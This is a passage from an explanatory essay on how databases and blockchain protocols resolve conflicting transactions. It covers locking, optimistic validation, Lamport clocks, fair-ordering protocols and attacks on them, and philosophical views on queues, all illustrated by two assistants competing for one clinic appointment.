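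Fail-on-Conflict is no longer the default for YugabyteDB's SQL interface. The current default, Wait-on-Conflict, has no priorities and makes a transaction wait until the transactions it conflicts with have finished. At the serializable level, Ana's and Ben's transactions would deadlock as they did with ordinary read locks, and the system would have to abort one of them.

### Last-write-wins

Some databases keep copies of the data on several machines and let each machine accept changes without first coordinating with the others. When the copies later differ, many such systems keep the value with the latest timestamp and discard the rest, a rule called last-write-wins. Ben's write has the timestamp 24 and Ana's has 30, so the system keeps Ana's name. This is the lost update again, an outcome that matches no serial order. Last-write-wins makes the copies match, but it doesn't require the system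 to withdraw the confirmation Ben already received.

A serializable database can let the later write stand when neither transaction reads the old value, because running the transactions one after the other could produce the same result. YugabyteDB, for example, allows two serializable transactions to write to the same place without reading it, and keeps the value from the last one to commit. A booking program that never checked whether the slot was free could therefore overwrite Ben's name even in a serializable database. The fault would lie with the program, which would overwrite an existing booking even if it ran alone.

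### Who wins under each policy

| Policy | Who gets 15:00? | What settles it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-committer-wins | Ben | committed first, at 25 | snapshot isolation |
| Optimistic validation, numbers given at the end of the read phase | Ben | finished reading first, at 25 | serializability |
| Optimistic validation, numbers given at the start | Ana | began first, at 0 | serializability |
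| Exclusive lock at first read | Ana | reached the slot first, at 0 | serializability |
| Read locks with deadlock detection | either | the system's choice of victim | serializability |
| Wound-wait or wait-die, with read locks | Ana | older transaction | serializability |
| No-Wait, with read locks | either | timing of retries | serializability |
| Random priorities, serializable level | either | the draw | serializability |
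| Random priorities, snapshot isolation | Ben | committed before Ana's write | snapshot isolation |
| Last-write-wins | Ana, though Ben also has a confirmation | latest write, at 30 | neither |

The methods in the locking rows provide serializability only if transactions follow the two-phase rule, which forbids a transaction from obtaining a lock after it has released one. *Two Phase Locking* proves that following this rule guarantees serializability. An arrow from one transaction to another in the precedence graph means that the first released a lock before the second obtained a conflicting one. If the arrows formed a cycle, some transaction in it would have released a lock before obtaining another, which the rule forbids. The graph therefore has no cycle, and the history is serializable.

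The proof doesn't depend on which transaction waited or aborted. The graph contains only committed transactions, so aborting a transaction keeps its node and arrows out, which may prevent a cycle but cannot create one. A designer can therefore change which transaction gets aborted without weakening the guarantee, as long as no other transaction has used its uncommitted changes. This is why many different policies have the same entry in the last column.

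Snapshot isolation is weaker than serializability because its first-committer-wins rule checks only whether concurrent transactions wrote the same data. Cahill and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital that must have at least one doctor on duty in every shift. Two doctors are on duty, and each asks to move to the reserve list. For each request, the program changes the doctor's status, counts the doctors still on duty, and commits unless the count is zero. If both requests run at once, each transaction's snapshot shows the other doctor still on duty. The transactions change different rows, so both may commit, leaving the shift with no doctor.

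This anomaly is called write skew. Under serializability, the request that came later in the serial order would roll back because nobody else would be on duty. Kung and Robinson's validation would also detect the conflict, because each transaction read a row that the other wrote. First-committer-wins can also miss the clinic's double booking, because each booking is a new row. According to Cahill and colleagues, in 2008 Oracle and PostgreSQL supplied snapshot isolation even when a programmer had asked for the serializable level.

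Cahill and colleagues make snapshot isolation serializable by detecting a pattern that every serialization anomaly contains. They record a dependency when one transaction reads an item and a concurrent transaction writes a newer version of it. If a transaction has one of these dependencies coming in and another going out, the system aborts one of the transactions involved, often the one in the middle. With two doctors, however, each transaction depends on the other, so both are in the middle. The method ensures that one doctor stays on duty, but the pattern provides no basis for choosing which one.

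### Arbitrary is not the same as random

None of these policies depends on Ana's referral, so if Ben had the referral and Ana the routine check, every row of the table would be the same. The choice is arbitrary in the sense that it has nothing to do with the claims, but it need not be random. If the same two assistants competed for 100 appointments with the same timings, first-committer-wins would give all 100 to Ben and wound-wait would give all 100 to Ana, whereas a fair coin would give each about 50.

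Most of the policies therefore favour some transactions over others. Optimistic methods favour transactions that finish quickly, while locking favours those that reach the item first. Even the order of a queue can favour some kinds of request. When several requests are waiting for the same row, YugabyteDB generally serves the one from the oldest transaction first, a practice its manual describes under the heading "Fairness". But it may serve a new request before a waiting one if the new request conflicts with no active transaction. If one transaction is reading a row and a second is waiting for an exclusive lock on it, a third that needs only a read lock can get one immediately.

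The bias against slow transactions is the best documented of these effects. Berenson and colleagues warn that snapshot isolation probably isn't good for long updates competing with short ones for heavily used items. The long ones are unlikely to be the first to write everything they change, "and so will probably be aborted". A simple model shows how quickly the disadvantage grows. Suppose many programs update a shared waiting list, and competing commits arrive at random, one every 20 seconds on average. A transaction that takes t seconds then survives with probability

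e^(−t/20)

A 5-second transaction like Ben's has about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, and a 40-second one like Ana's has about a 14 per cent chance. If each restarts until it succeeds, the short transaction needs 1.3 attempts on average and finishes after about 6 seconds, while the long one needs 7.4 and finishes after nearly 5 minutes. The long transaction takes 46 times as long to finish, although each attempt is only eight times as long.

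An assistant may be slow because it is checking more carefully, or because its user has a poor connection. Google Cloud recommends Spanner's optimistic mode for low-priority work with long-running transactions, such as those from mobile clients with slow connections, because their read locks could otherwise hold up everyone else's writes. But it also warns, on the same page, that optimistic transactions may abort repeatedly when many others are writing to the same data. The recommendation therefore protects other users from delay, while people with slow connections bear more of the risk that their transactions will be aborted.

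Locking instead delays other transactions. With an exclusive lock, Ben's assistant has to wait 20 seconds for a transaction that Ben has nothing to do with. Berenson and colleagues acknowledge that long updates cause a real problem under locking as well. They add that if a system's owners respond by banning long updates, snapshot isolation would also be acceptable.

Kung and Robinson's method has a further disadvantage for slow transactions. To validate a transaction, the system needs a list of the writes of every other transaction that committed while it was running, but the system can store only a limited number of these lists. If a transaction runs for so long that the system has discarded a list it needs, validation fails even if no conflict occurred. Assigning transaction numbers at the start of the read phase would avoid this problem.

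A transaction suffers starvation if it repeatedly aborts or waits while others get through. Kung and Robinson expected this to be rare but proposed a remedy. The system counts a transaction's failed validations and, after too many, restarts it while preventing every other transaction from committing. This effectively locks the entire database against other writers, so the starving transaction is certain to finish. Wound-wait avoids starvation less drastically, provided that a transaction keeps its original timestamp when it restarts. The transaction eventually becomes the oldest in the system, and then no other transaction can abort it.

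These remedies guarantee that a transaction will finish, which is enough for a program that only has to add an entry to a waiting list, but they don't guarantee Ana an appointment. If her restarted transaction finds Ben's name in the slot and reports that the slot is taken, it has still succeeded by the database's standards and no longer counts as starved.

### Priorities that someone assigns

A policy can also favor transactions marked as more important. Ye and colleagues built Polaris, an optimistic method with several priority levels, on top of an earlier method, Silo. Each record has a priority field and a version number that changes with every update. A transaction with raised priority reserves each record it reads. Transactions with lower priority can still read a reserved record but cannot write to it, and one with higher priority can take over the reservation. Among transactions of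 equal priority, Polaris remains fully optimistic.

Ana's assistant reserves the slot at second 0. If the clinic gives her transaction the higher priority, Ben's assistant can read the slot at second 20, but his transaction aborts when it tries to write at second 24, and Ana's transaction commits at second 40. If Ben's transaction has the higher priority, it takes over the reservation and commits at second 25. The clinic can thus choose either winner without changing the timings.

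Ye and colleagues prove that both results are serializable. Before a transaction commits, Polaris locks every record it will write and then checks that every record it read still has the same version number. The outcome therefore matches running the committed transactions one at a time, in the order they finished obtaining those locks. Priorities affect which transactions may write but don't affect the version check. If the counter that identifies reservations wraps around and the system removes a reservation too early, a low-priority transaction may get ahead of a high-priority one, but the history is still serializable. They also prove that a transaction will not abort if it is the only active one at the highest priority level.

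In a test with heavy competition for a few records, Ye and colleagues gave 5 per cent of transactions a high priority. They measured tail latency, the time that the slowest transactions take. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one transaction in a thousand exceeds, high-priority transactions were 13 times faster than low-priority ones. Of the high-priority transactions, 99.99 per cent committed in under 0.2 milliseconds, after at most three aborts. Tail latency for low-priority transactions was modestly higher than under Silo, at 3.0 milliseconds compared with 2.6.

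Giving some transactions high priority also reduced the system's total throughput. It completed 516,000 transactions a second when none had high priority, 483,000 when 5 per cent did, and a low of 313,000 when 70 per cent did. Throughput fell because reservations cause more low-priority transactions to abort and take extra work to maintain. Ye and colleagues conclude that a database free to assign priorities should leave most transactions at the lowest level.

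Polaris can also raise priorities automatically to prevent starvation. If p₀ is a transaction's initial priority and a is the number of times it has aborted, its priority is

p = p₀ for a < 8, and p = p₀ + ⌊(a − 8)/3⌋ for a ≥ 8

The brackets mean rounding down, so the first increase comes after 11 aborts. With 64 threads competing for the same records, this halved Silo's latency at the 99.9th percentile and reduced throughput by only 1.8 per cent. Under even heavier competition, that latency was 17 times lower than Silo's and throughput 1.9 times higher. The formula favours transactions that have failed before, which resembles a claim based on waiting. But it counts aborts rather than time, so a fast program can collect 11 aborts while a slow one is still on its first attempt.

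Priority helps only while the transactions overlap. If Ana's assistant had started at second 26, no priority level would have recovered the appointment, because Ben's transaction had committed by then.

Somebody also has to supply the initial priorities. Ye and colleagues describe Polaris as enforcing priorities it receives from users or from a policy within the database, and they mention importance and urgency as possible grounds. Polaris cannot establish that Ana's referral is genuine or that it should outrank a routine check. If the clinic let each assistant set its own level, both could choose the highest of the 16 available. Their priorities would then be equal, and Ben would get the appointment by finishing first.

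## Whether the clock can say who was first

Ana's assistant started 20 seconds before Ben's, yet several conflict-resolution policies give Ben the appointment. A guarantee stronger than serializability, which also ties the order of transactions to real time, would not settle the matter in Ana's favour. It constrains only transactions that do not overlap, and Ana's overlaps with Ben's.

### Guarantees that respect real time

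*Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) defines strict serializability by adding one condition to ordinary serializability. An execution is strictly serializable if it matches a serial order in which any transaction that finished before another started also comes before it.

In theory, the condition excludes some results that ordinary serializability permits. Suppose Ana's assistant finishes its transaction at second 40 after being told that 15:00 is taken, although nobody has booked it. Ben's assistant starts its transaction at second 41 and gets the slot. This result is serializable because it matches the serial order in which Ben's transaction comes first. It is not strictly serializable, because Ana's transaction finished before Ben's started. According to Herlihy and Wing, two-phase locking provides the stricter guarantee, but some methods that keep several timestamped versions of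 each item do not.

Linearizability is the special case in which each transaction is a single operation on a single object, such as adding a name to a waiting list. Every operation must appear to take effect at one instant between the call and the response. For a history H of calls and responses, let inv(e) be the moment when a program calls operation e and res(e) the moment when it gets the answer. Then

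e₀ <H e₁ if res(e₀) comes before inv(e₁)

H is linearizable if it is equivalent to a sequential history S that follows the object's rules and preserves every ordering in <H. Operations still in progress may be treated as finished or as not yet begun. <H is only a partial order because it does not order overlapping operations.

If each assistant's whole transaction counts as one operation, Ana's runs from second 0 to second 40 and Ben's from second 20 to second 25. Neither precedes the other, because neither ends before the other begins. In Herlihy and Wing's terms, Ben's operation "lies within" Ana's. Ana's may take effect at second 10, before Ben's, or at second 35, after it. Strict serializability therefore allows both serial orders, as ordinary serializability did, and doesn't determine who gets the appointment.

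Even a queue, which exists to keep things in order, has this gap. In one of Herlihy and Wing's examples, a program adds an item to a queue by reserving the next free position and then storing the item there. Suppose Ana's assistant reserves position 1 and Ben's reserves position 2. Ben's assistant stores his name and finishes while Ana's is still running. The receptionist's program then searches the positions from 1 upwards and takes the first name it finds. If Ana's name is there when the program checks position 1, the receptionist calls Ana; otherwise, the receptionist calls Ben. Herlihy and Wing find this "perfectly acceptable" because both results are linearizable, and it is acceptable for their purpose of proving that programs are correct.

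### Happened before

A single computer can put its own events in one sequence, but several computers need further rules to put all their events in one sequence. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) begins with the example of an airline that should grant a reservation if the passenger requests it before the flight fills up. The paper then examines what "before" can mean when computers communicate only by messages that take time to arrive.

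Lamport defines a relation called happened-before, written →, without using clocks:

- If a and b are events in the same process (a running program) and a comes first, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

So a → b means a could have affected b. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other in this sense. Suppose the clinic has two branches, each with its own computer. Ana's assistant sends a request to the north branch at second 0, and Ben's sends one to the south branch at second 20. If no message passed from Ana's side to Ben's in the meantime, the requests are concurrent, even though Ana's was sent 20 seconds earlier.

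A booking system still needs a total order, and Lamport builds one with logical clocks. Each process keeps a counter and raises it between events. It stamps every message with the counter's value, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. If a → b, then a has the lower number. The reverse does not hold, because the counters track events rather than seconds. If Ana's busy branch has a counter at 57 and Ben's is at 12, Ben's request gets the lower number and goes first, even if Ana asked earlier.

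Two events can also have the same number. Lamport breaks such ties with "any arbitrary total ordering" of the processes, which permanently gives some computers priority over others. In a footnote, he describes a "fairer" method that varies the priority with the clock value. With two computers numbered 0 and 1, computer 1 would win ties at odd values and computer 0 would win ties at even values. Lamport uses the total order to allocate a resource that only one process can hold at a time, and requires the system to grant requests in the order processes make them. He points out that this requirement does not determine which of two concurrent requests goes first.

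A central computer that orders requests by arrival can also get the order wrong. Suppose Ana's assistant sends it a request and then messages Ben's assistant, which responds by sending its own request. Ben's request may travel faster and arrive first, even though Ana's was sent first.

Lamport also warns that the system's order may differ from the one that its users perceive. A person sends a request from one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who sends a request from a different computer. The friend's request can get the lower number, because the phone call took place outside the system. One remedy is for the caller to pass on the first request's timestamp, so that the friend can ask for a later one. The other is to use physical clocks that agree closely enough. Let μ be a lower limit on the time one event needs to affect another on a different computer, ε the largest difference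 between any two clocks, and κ the largest error in the rate at which a clock runs. The anomaly cannot occur if

ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ

For ordinary quartz clocks, κ is about one in a million. If the phone call takes at least five seconds, clocks that agree to within just under five seconds are accurate enough.

Physical clocks could also show that Ana's assistant started 20 seconds before Ben's, since that gap is far larger than the error of any decent clock. The clinic would still have to decide whether starting first should determine who wins.

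### Which event counts as being first

Ben told his assistant yesterday evening to take any free appointment, while Ana decided this morning, after seeing the doctor, to book. Ana's assistant sends its booking at second 22 over a slow connection, so it reaches the clinic at second 30. Ben's assistant sends its booking at second 23, and it arrives at second 24.

| Event | Ana | Ben | Who is first? |
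|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides to book | this morning | yesterday evening | Ben |
| Assistant sends the booking | second 22 | second 23 | Ana |
| Booking arrives at the clinic | second 30 | second 24 | Ben |
| Assistant asks for a lock on the slot | second 0 | second 20 | Ana |
| Assistant asks to commit | second 40 | second 25 | Ben |

The locking row assumes that the database takes an exclusive lock at the first read, which would delay Ben's later steps. The other rows assume no such lock. Even if all the times are exactly right, the clinic's answer depends on which row it chooses.

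The clinic's computer can directly observe only the last three events. *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* (Kelkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) considers ordering transactions by when people send them, but sets the idea aside for most purposes because it would require a trustworthy timestamp from each sender's machine and a network that could not delay messages for an arbitrary time. The paper uses the order of arrival instead. That choice is sensible because computers can observe when messages arrive, but it does not show that Ben deserves credit for a faster connection.

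### When the replicas disagree

Blockchain researchers have tried hardest to make the order of transactions fair, because in their systems it affects who makes money. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called replicas, maintain together. They use a consensus protocol to agree on one sequence of transactions, even if some replicas are faulty or dishonest. Kelkar and colleagues observe that the replicas can agree perfectly on any sequence. In most protocols a single replica, the leader, proposes the order, and a dishonest leader can put its own purchase ahead of a customer's. *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such manipulation has extracted more than $686 million from users of Ethereum, a large blockchain.

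Kelkar and colleagues propose a condition called receive-order-fairness. If at least a fraction γ of the replicas receive one transaction before another, every honest replica must output the two in that order. The fraction γ is greater than one half and at most 1.

Suppose the clinic keeps three replicas of its diary, and this time Cleo wants 15:00 as well.

| Replica | First to arrive | Second | Third |
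|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| 2 | Ben | Cleo | Ana |
| 3 | Cleo | Ana | Ben |

Replicas 1 and 3 received Ana's request before Ben's. Replicas 1 and 2 received Ben's before Cleo's, and replicas 2 and 3 received Cleo's before Ana's. If γ is two thirds, Ana must come before Ben, Ben before Cleo, and Cleo before Ana, which is impossible in any sequence. Whoever gets the appointment, two of the three replicas received somebody else's request earlier. This is the Condorcet paradox, familiar from elections in which each voter has a clear ranking but the majority preferences form a cycle. It arises here even though every replica honestly reports the order in which it received the requests.

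Raising γ does not help much. Kelkar and colleagues extend the pattern to n replicas and n requests by starting each replica's list one place further along. All but one of the replicas then support each link in the cycle, so with 100 replicas the majorities are 99 to 1. If γ is 1, the condition applies only when the replicas are unanimous, but a single dishonest replica can still make it unachievable. In the clinic's table, one replica dissents from each of the three links. If that replica might be lying, the link might really be unanimous, and the protocol has to satisfy it. Since the protocol cannot identify the lying replica, it has to satisfy all three links at once. These proofs assume that a request can reach some replicas much later than others. If every request reached all of them almost immediately, no cycle could form.

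Even without a cycle, a fair order between two requests cannot always be guaranteed. *Quick Order Fairness* (Cachin, Mićić and colleagues, 2021) counts how many honest replicas favour each order and shows that, if f replicas may be faulty and the two counts differ by less than 2f, no protocol can guarantee a fair order. With ten replicas, of which three may be faulty, a six-to-one split among the seven honest replicas would not be enough, and all seven would have to agree.

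### The order inside a batch

Kelkar and colleagues respond by weakening "before" to "no later than". Their Aequitas protocols put the members of a cycle into a single batch and guarantee fairness only between batches. Most later protocols adopt this version, now usually called batch-order-fairness. The paper on *Herring* (2026), one of those later protocols, confirms that any order within a batch counts as fair.

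The replicas must still agree on an order within the batch. Vafadar and Khabbazian (2023), in *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering*, report that Aequitas suggests alphabetical order, and He and colleagues give sorting by transaction identifier as an example. The choice would hardly matter for three unrelated payments. But if Ana, Ben and Cleo are in the same batch and want the same appointment, fairness between batches has no bearing on who gets it. Alphabetical order would give it to Ana only because of her name.

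In *Fair Ordering in Replicated Systems via Streaming Social Choice*, Ramseyer and Goel (2023) point out that a protocol could satisfy the definition by putting every transaction into one batch. They also require batches to be about as small as possible, and they order transactions with Ranked Pairs, a voting method that considers the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle.

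Suppose nine replicas receive the three requests. Four receive them in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, two in the order Ben, Cleo, Ana, and three in the order Cleo, Ana, Ben. Ana is then ahead of Ben on seven replicas, Ben ahead of Cleo on six, and Cleo ahead of Ana on five. Ranked Pairs keeps the majorities of seven and six, drops the majority of five, and puts Ana first. This makes better use of the evidence than alphabetical order. But in the clinic's three-replica cycle, each majority is two to one, so the result depends on how the method breaks ties. Ramseyer and Goel design their tie-breaking rule to keep transactions moving, because a badly chosen rule could prevent the system from ever outputting anything.

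An outsider can create cycles deliberately. Vafadar and Khabbazian show that two extra requests, X and Y, are enough, even if all the replicas are honest. Suppose every replica receives Ben's booking before Ana's. The attacker divides the replicas into three groups of about equal size, then sends X followed by Y to the first group and only Y to the second. After Ben's and Ana's bookings arrive, the attacker sends X to the second group and X followed by Y to the third.

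| Group of replicas | Order received |
|---|---|
| First | X, Y, Ben, Ana |
| Second | Y, Ben, Ana, X |
| Third | Ben, Ana, X, Y |

Two groups received X before Y, two received Y before Ben, and two received Ana before X. Since all of them received Ben before Ana, these orders form a cycle, and all four requests go into one batch. If the protocol then sorts the batch alphabetically, Ana gets the appointment, although every replica received Ben's booking before hers. A longer pause adds more requests to the batch, including some that arrived far apart, as long as the attack fits within one round of the consensus protocol.

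A better rule for the batch can reduce the damage. Themis, a successor to Aequitas, finds a cycle that passes through every transaction in the batch and cuts it to make a sequence. Feng, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Causal Overtaking in Fair Transaction Ordering*, note that Themis has the option of cutting the cycle at its weakest link. In the clinic's case, the link from Ben to Ana is the only unanimous one, so the cut would fall elsewhere and Ben would stay ahead of Ana.

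### Newer protocols

Recent protocols have made fair ordering faster and harder to manipulate. A leader in Themis can still choose which replicas' reports to use. *FairDAG* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes much of that freedom by having every replica broadcast its own list. At γ = 1, its version of batch-order-fairness can tolerate ten dishonest replicas with 31 in total, where Themis needs 41. But the protocol relies on no attacker controlling the network between users and replicas, because such an attacker could decide the order of arrival and therefore the final order.

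Themis also requires every replica to repeat the leader's calculations, and that work grows with the square of the number of transactions. *Proof-Carrying Fair Ordering* (Ren, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the leader attach evidence that the order is fair, so the other replicas only need to check that evidence. The system by He and colleagues sorts transactions within small clusters to try to stop cycles from spreading through a batch. With 101 replicas, it had a delay of 180 milliseconds, compared with 779 for Themis. In a simulated attack, transactions moved at most 34 positions from their proper place, down from 301.

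Feng and colleagues describe an attack that is harder to fix. An attacker sees someone's request and gets a rival request to most replicas before the original arrives. This is possible because the direct route across the internet is not always the quickest. Suppose Ana's request needs 100 milliseconds to reach a certain honest replica and only 40 to reach a dishonest one. The dishonest replica alerts a program 30 milliseconds away, which sends a rival request that reaches the honest replica 20 milliseconds later. The rival request therefore arrives after 90 milliseconds, 10 ahead of Ana's. By sending identical copies from several places, the attacker can get ahead of the original at many replicas at once. In simulations of Themis with 101 replicas, the rival request ran first in 79.1 per cent of cases with delays measured between Amazon data centres, and in 89.8 per cent with delays from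 another network, WonderProxy.

The honest replicas in these simulations report truthfully that the response arrived first. Feng and colleagues prove that an innocent history can produce identical reports, if someone sent the rival request slightly before Ana's and it travelled by a slower route. The rival request should go first in the innocent history, but Ana's should go first in the attack. A rule that uses only arrival records must treat the two cases alike, so it will sometimes get one of them wrong. As a partial remedy, Feng and colleagues group nearby replicas into regions and give each region one vote. In tests with 21 replicas in five regions, this roughly halved the attack's success rate and reversed fewer than 2 per cent of the ordinary pairs that all honest replicas had received in the same order.

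*Byzantine Ordered Consensus without Byzantine Oligarchy* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Pompē protocol, which extends linearizability to replicas' timestamps. If every honest replica's timestamp for one request is earlier than every honest replica's timestamp for another, the earlier request must come first. If the timestamps overlap, either order is allowed, much as it was for Ana's and Ben's overlapping transactions. *Equal Opportunity* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that fast connections and favourable locations then tend to determine the result. It gives the example of two people, one in Europe and one in Australia, who send competing requests for a $200,000 profit at the same moment. If the system puts the European first three times in four, the European's chance is worth $150,000 and the Australian's $50,000. Another way to order such close arrivals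 is by chance.

Their remedy is to add a random delay to each timestamp after the replicas have agreed on it. Let Δnet be the longest network delay and Δnoise the longest random delay. Requests that people send more than Δnet + Δnoise apart always come out in the order of sending. For two simultaneous requests, an attacker who controls the timestamps within the limits of Δnet can move the odds away from one half by at least

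ε = 1 / (2(k + 1))

where k is the number of whole times that Δnet fits into Δnoise. With no added delay, k is 0 and ε is one half, so the attacker can dictate the order. With a network delay of 0.4 seconds and random delays of up to 2 seconds, k is 5 and ε is one twelfth, which keeps each person's chance between about 42 and 58 per cent if the designer chooses the best distribution. The price is that the system guarantees the correct order only for requests more than 2.4 seconds apart. If Ana's and Ben's requests date from the start of their transactions, 20 seconds apart, Ana always comes first. If they date from the sending of the bookings, one second apart, chance may decide.

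Zhang and colleagues base this design on a general idea of fairness. A ranking should depend only on relevant features, and requests with the same relevant features should have the same chance. For blockchains, they treat the time of the request and the fee its sender offers as relevant, and location, wealth and connection speed as irrelevant. Their model would work just as well if a clinic counted medical urgency as relevant, but the proofs apply only after someone has chosen the relevant features.

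Kelkar and colleagues justify following the order of arrival by analogy with simpler consensus problems, in which honest replicas that all start with the same value must agree on that value. Similarly, if all honest replicas received one transaction before another, the ledger should keep it first. This is a good argument against letting a dishonest leader override what the other replicas observed, but it assumes that arrival is the right thing for them to observe. Suppose every replica receives Ben's booking well before Ana's, and one replica moves Ana's ahead because her doctor has marked the referral urgent. Ramseyer and Goel explain that these protocols count a replica as honest only if it reports transactions in the order they arrived. This replica would therefore be classed as faulty, as would one that moved Ana's booking in return for a bribe.

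## When coming first is a good reason to win

Most people in a queue believe that whoever came first should go first, and the designers of fair-ordering protocols have built the same belief into blockchains. In *First Come, First Served?*, John and Millum (2020) observe that hospitals, housing authorities and shops all allocate things by waiting time, although nobody had worked out in general why it should count. They conclude that waiting longer does not by itself strengthen anyone's claim, but that it can matter indirectly, because people have a duty to respect a reasonably just queue that already exists, and because a queue is often a good way to choose between people with similar claims. Both reasons have conditions, and the order in which a database commits transactions may not meet them.

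### Does waiting create a claim?

John and Millum ask whether waiting longer by itself strengthens a person's claim to something, all else being equal. They set aside the discomfort of waiting, which is a harm in its own right.

A supermarket queue suggests that coming first can be a good reason to win, even when a different order would reduce the total wait. Suppose the first shopper has a full trolley, which takes five minutes to check out, and the second has two items, which take one minute. In order of arrival, the first leaves after five minutes and the second after six. If they swap places, the second leaves after one minute and the first after six, so the second saves five minutes and the first loses only one. Yet most people would be outraged if the second shopper simply stepped in front, as though the first had a right that the time saved could not override.

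John and Millum doubt that arriving first gives anyone a right to a scarce good, partly because no plausible theory supports such a right. The nearest candidate is John Locke's account of property. In his account, people can come to own unowned things by working on them, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Whoever takes the last kidney leaves none, so Locke's account cannot give the first arrival a right to a scarce good. It also cannot give anyone a right to the 15:00 appointment, because that appointment is the last one and already belongs to the clinic.

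Intuitions about queues vary with local custom, too. In most of the United Kingdom, people board a bus in the order they reached the stop, while in many parts of the United States a passenger who insisted on that order would baffle people. Shoppers with full trolleys don't feel wronged by an express checkout, although it lets later arrivals leave earlier, as pushing in does. John and Millum also imagine a government that announces it will distribute a scarce flu drug and gives a commission until the end of the week to set the criteria. Frightened people start queuing at once, but John and Millum doubt that the commission must give the queue any weight.

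At second 0, Ana's position is similar to that of the people queuing for the flu drug. Her assistant read the slot before Ben's did, but the clinic has never announced that reading first counts. It also hasn't announced that committing first counts, a rule that would help Ben.

### The duty not to push in

John and Millum explain the anger at the checkout with a duty of fairness, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. When people restrict their own freedom under rules that benefit everyone, those who share the benefit owe the same restraint. In a queue at a ticket machine, everyone except the person at the front gives up going straight to the machine, and in return they all avoid a scramble. Someone who cuts in at the front takes advantage of the others' restraint and makes each of them wait longer. Express checkouts break no rule that the shoppers have accepted, so they cause no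 resentment.

Rawls's principle is controversial as a reason to obey the law, because citizens receive many benefits from the state that they never chose and cannot refuse. John and Millum reply that queues avoid this objection, since anyone can decline the benefit by not joining. Their reply is convincing for a ticket machine but less so for Ana, who cannot book at this clinic without using its system and cannot tell that a race is under way.

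The duty also applies to the people who run a queue. An organisation that has announced first come, first served has made a commitment to those who wait, and it needs a strong reason to break it. The clinic also has a strong reason to honour Ben's confirmation once it has sent it. But that reason arises only when Ben's transaction commits, so it cannot justify letting his transaction commit ahead of Ana's. If Ana's had committed first, the clinic would have had the same reason to honour her confirmation.

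### Reasons to choose a queue

An organisation setting up a new system has no commitments yet, so it needs other reasons to choose a queue, such as efficiency. A hospital can give an intensive-care bed to the first eligible patient immediately, whereas a lottery or a ranking by benefit requires staff to identify the other candidates before choosing. The patient may not survive the delay, and the staff don't know who will arrive tomorrow. Food, some vaccines and donated organs also lose value while someone decides who gets them. People form queues with little supervision, as at a buffet, and anyone who sees a long line can decide not to join. Waiting may also be a rough sign of benefit, since football fans who camp outside the box office probably want the seats most.

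These advantages shrink when the organisation can easily find out who needs the good more. John and Millum suggest giving priority for a kidney to the patients who match it much better, because information about the match takes little effort to get compared with the difference it makes, and using waiting time among patients who match about equally well. The clinic is in a similar position. Committing Ben's booking at once gives him a quick answer, but a short delay would harm nobody unless 15:00 is only minutes away, and an urgent-referral flag would be quick to read.

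### Bottlenecks and scarcity

John and Millum also argue that queues promote equality. Their argument is clearest for a bottleneck, where everyone eventually gets the good and the allocation rule decides only when. In their first example, ten people need a kidney and none is available. Each day, one more person needs a kidney and one kidney becomes available. If kidneys go to patients in order of arrival, everyone after the first ten waits exactly ten days. Under a lottery, some patients would wait a day and others for weeks.

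In their second example, kidneys are scarce because two new patients arrive each day but still only one kidney does. The table gives each patient's wait in days, first with kidneys given in order of arrival and then after the allocator swaps C's kidney with E's.

| Patient | Starts waiting | Wait by order of arrival | Wait after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | day 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | day 1 | 1 | 1 |
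| C | day 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D | day 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | day 3 | 2 | 0 |
| F | day 3 | 3 | 3 |

The six patients wait nine days in total either way, but the switch makes their waits more unequal. The squared differences from the 1.5-day average add up to 5.5 before the switch and 9.5 after it. John and Millum cite a 1962 proof by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman that serving people in order of arrival keeps this spread as small as possible. The allocator could equalise the waits by holding kidneys back until every patient had waited three days, but that would help nobody and make everyone except F worse off.

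The argument assumes that each day of waiting harms every patient equally. The second example also assumes that nobody dies on the list, which could not stay true for long because the line grows by one person a day and the hundredth patient would wait 50 days. John and Millum think that order of arrival still gives the most equal distribution when some patients die waiting, as long as their prospects were similar when they joined. But order of arrival then determines who goes without a kidney as well as who gets one sooner.

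The clinic's appointment can be either kind of good, depending on how one describes it. The 15:00 slot is scarce, because whoever loses it will never have it. But Ana and Ben want the slot only so they can see a doctor. If the clinic has more appointments later in the week, they face a bottleneck, where both will see a doctor and the conflict determines only who does so sooner.

Equality gives the clinic no reason to follow any particular order for the scarce slot, because one person gets the whole appointment and the other gets nothing however the clinic chooses. For the bottleneck, equality would favour the person who had waited longer if delay were equally bad for both, but it is presumably worse for Ana.

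Commit order also gives no priority to people who have already missed out. Queues work well in a bottleneck because everyone who waits moves closer to the front. At a bakery with numbered tickets, the customer with ticket 42 is served right after 41. An aborted transaction leaves no trace in the record, so when Ana's assistant tries for a slot the next morning, it has no priority over the other assistants and may lose again. Even someone with an even chance at each slot would lose five in a row one time in 32. If the clinic recorded failed requests and offered Ana the next free appointment, losing 15:00 would only delay her.

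### Queues and lotteries

Many philosophers recommend a lottery when several people have equal claims to a scarce good. *Allocation of Treatment Slots in Elective Mental Health Care* (Haustein and Jox, 2024) summarises the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, and that an allocator should hold a lottery when claims are equal or roughly equal. A clinic cannot give one appointment to two people, but it can give each of them the same chance. On this view, an equal lottery would suit two patients who both needed a routine check, but not Ana and Ben, because Ana's claim is stronger.

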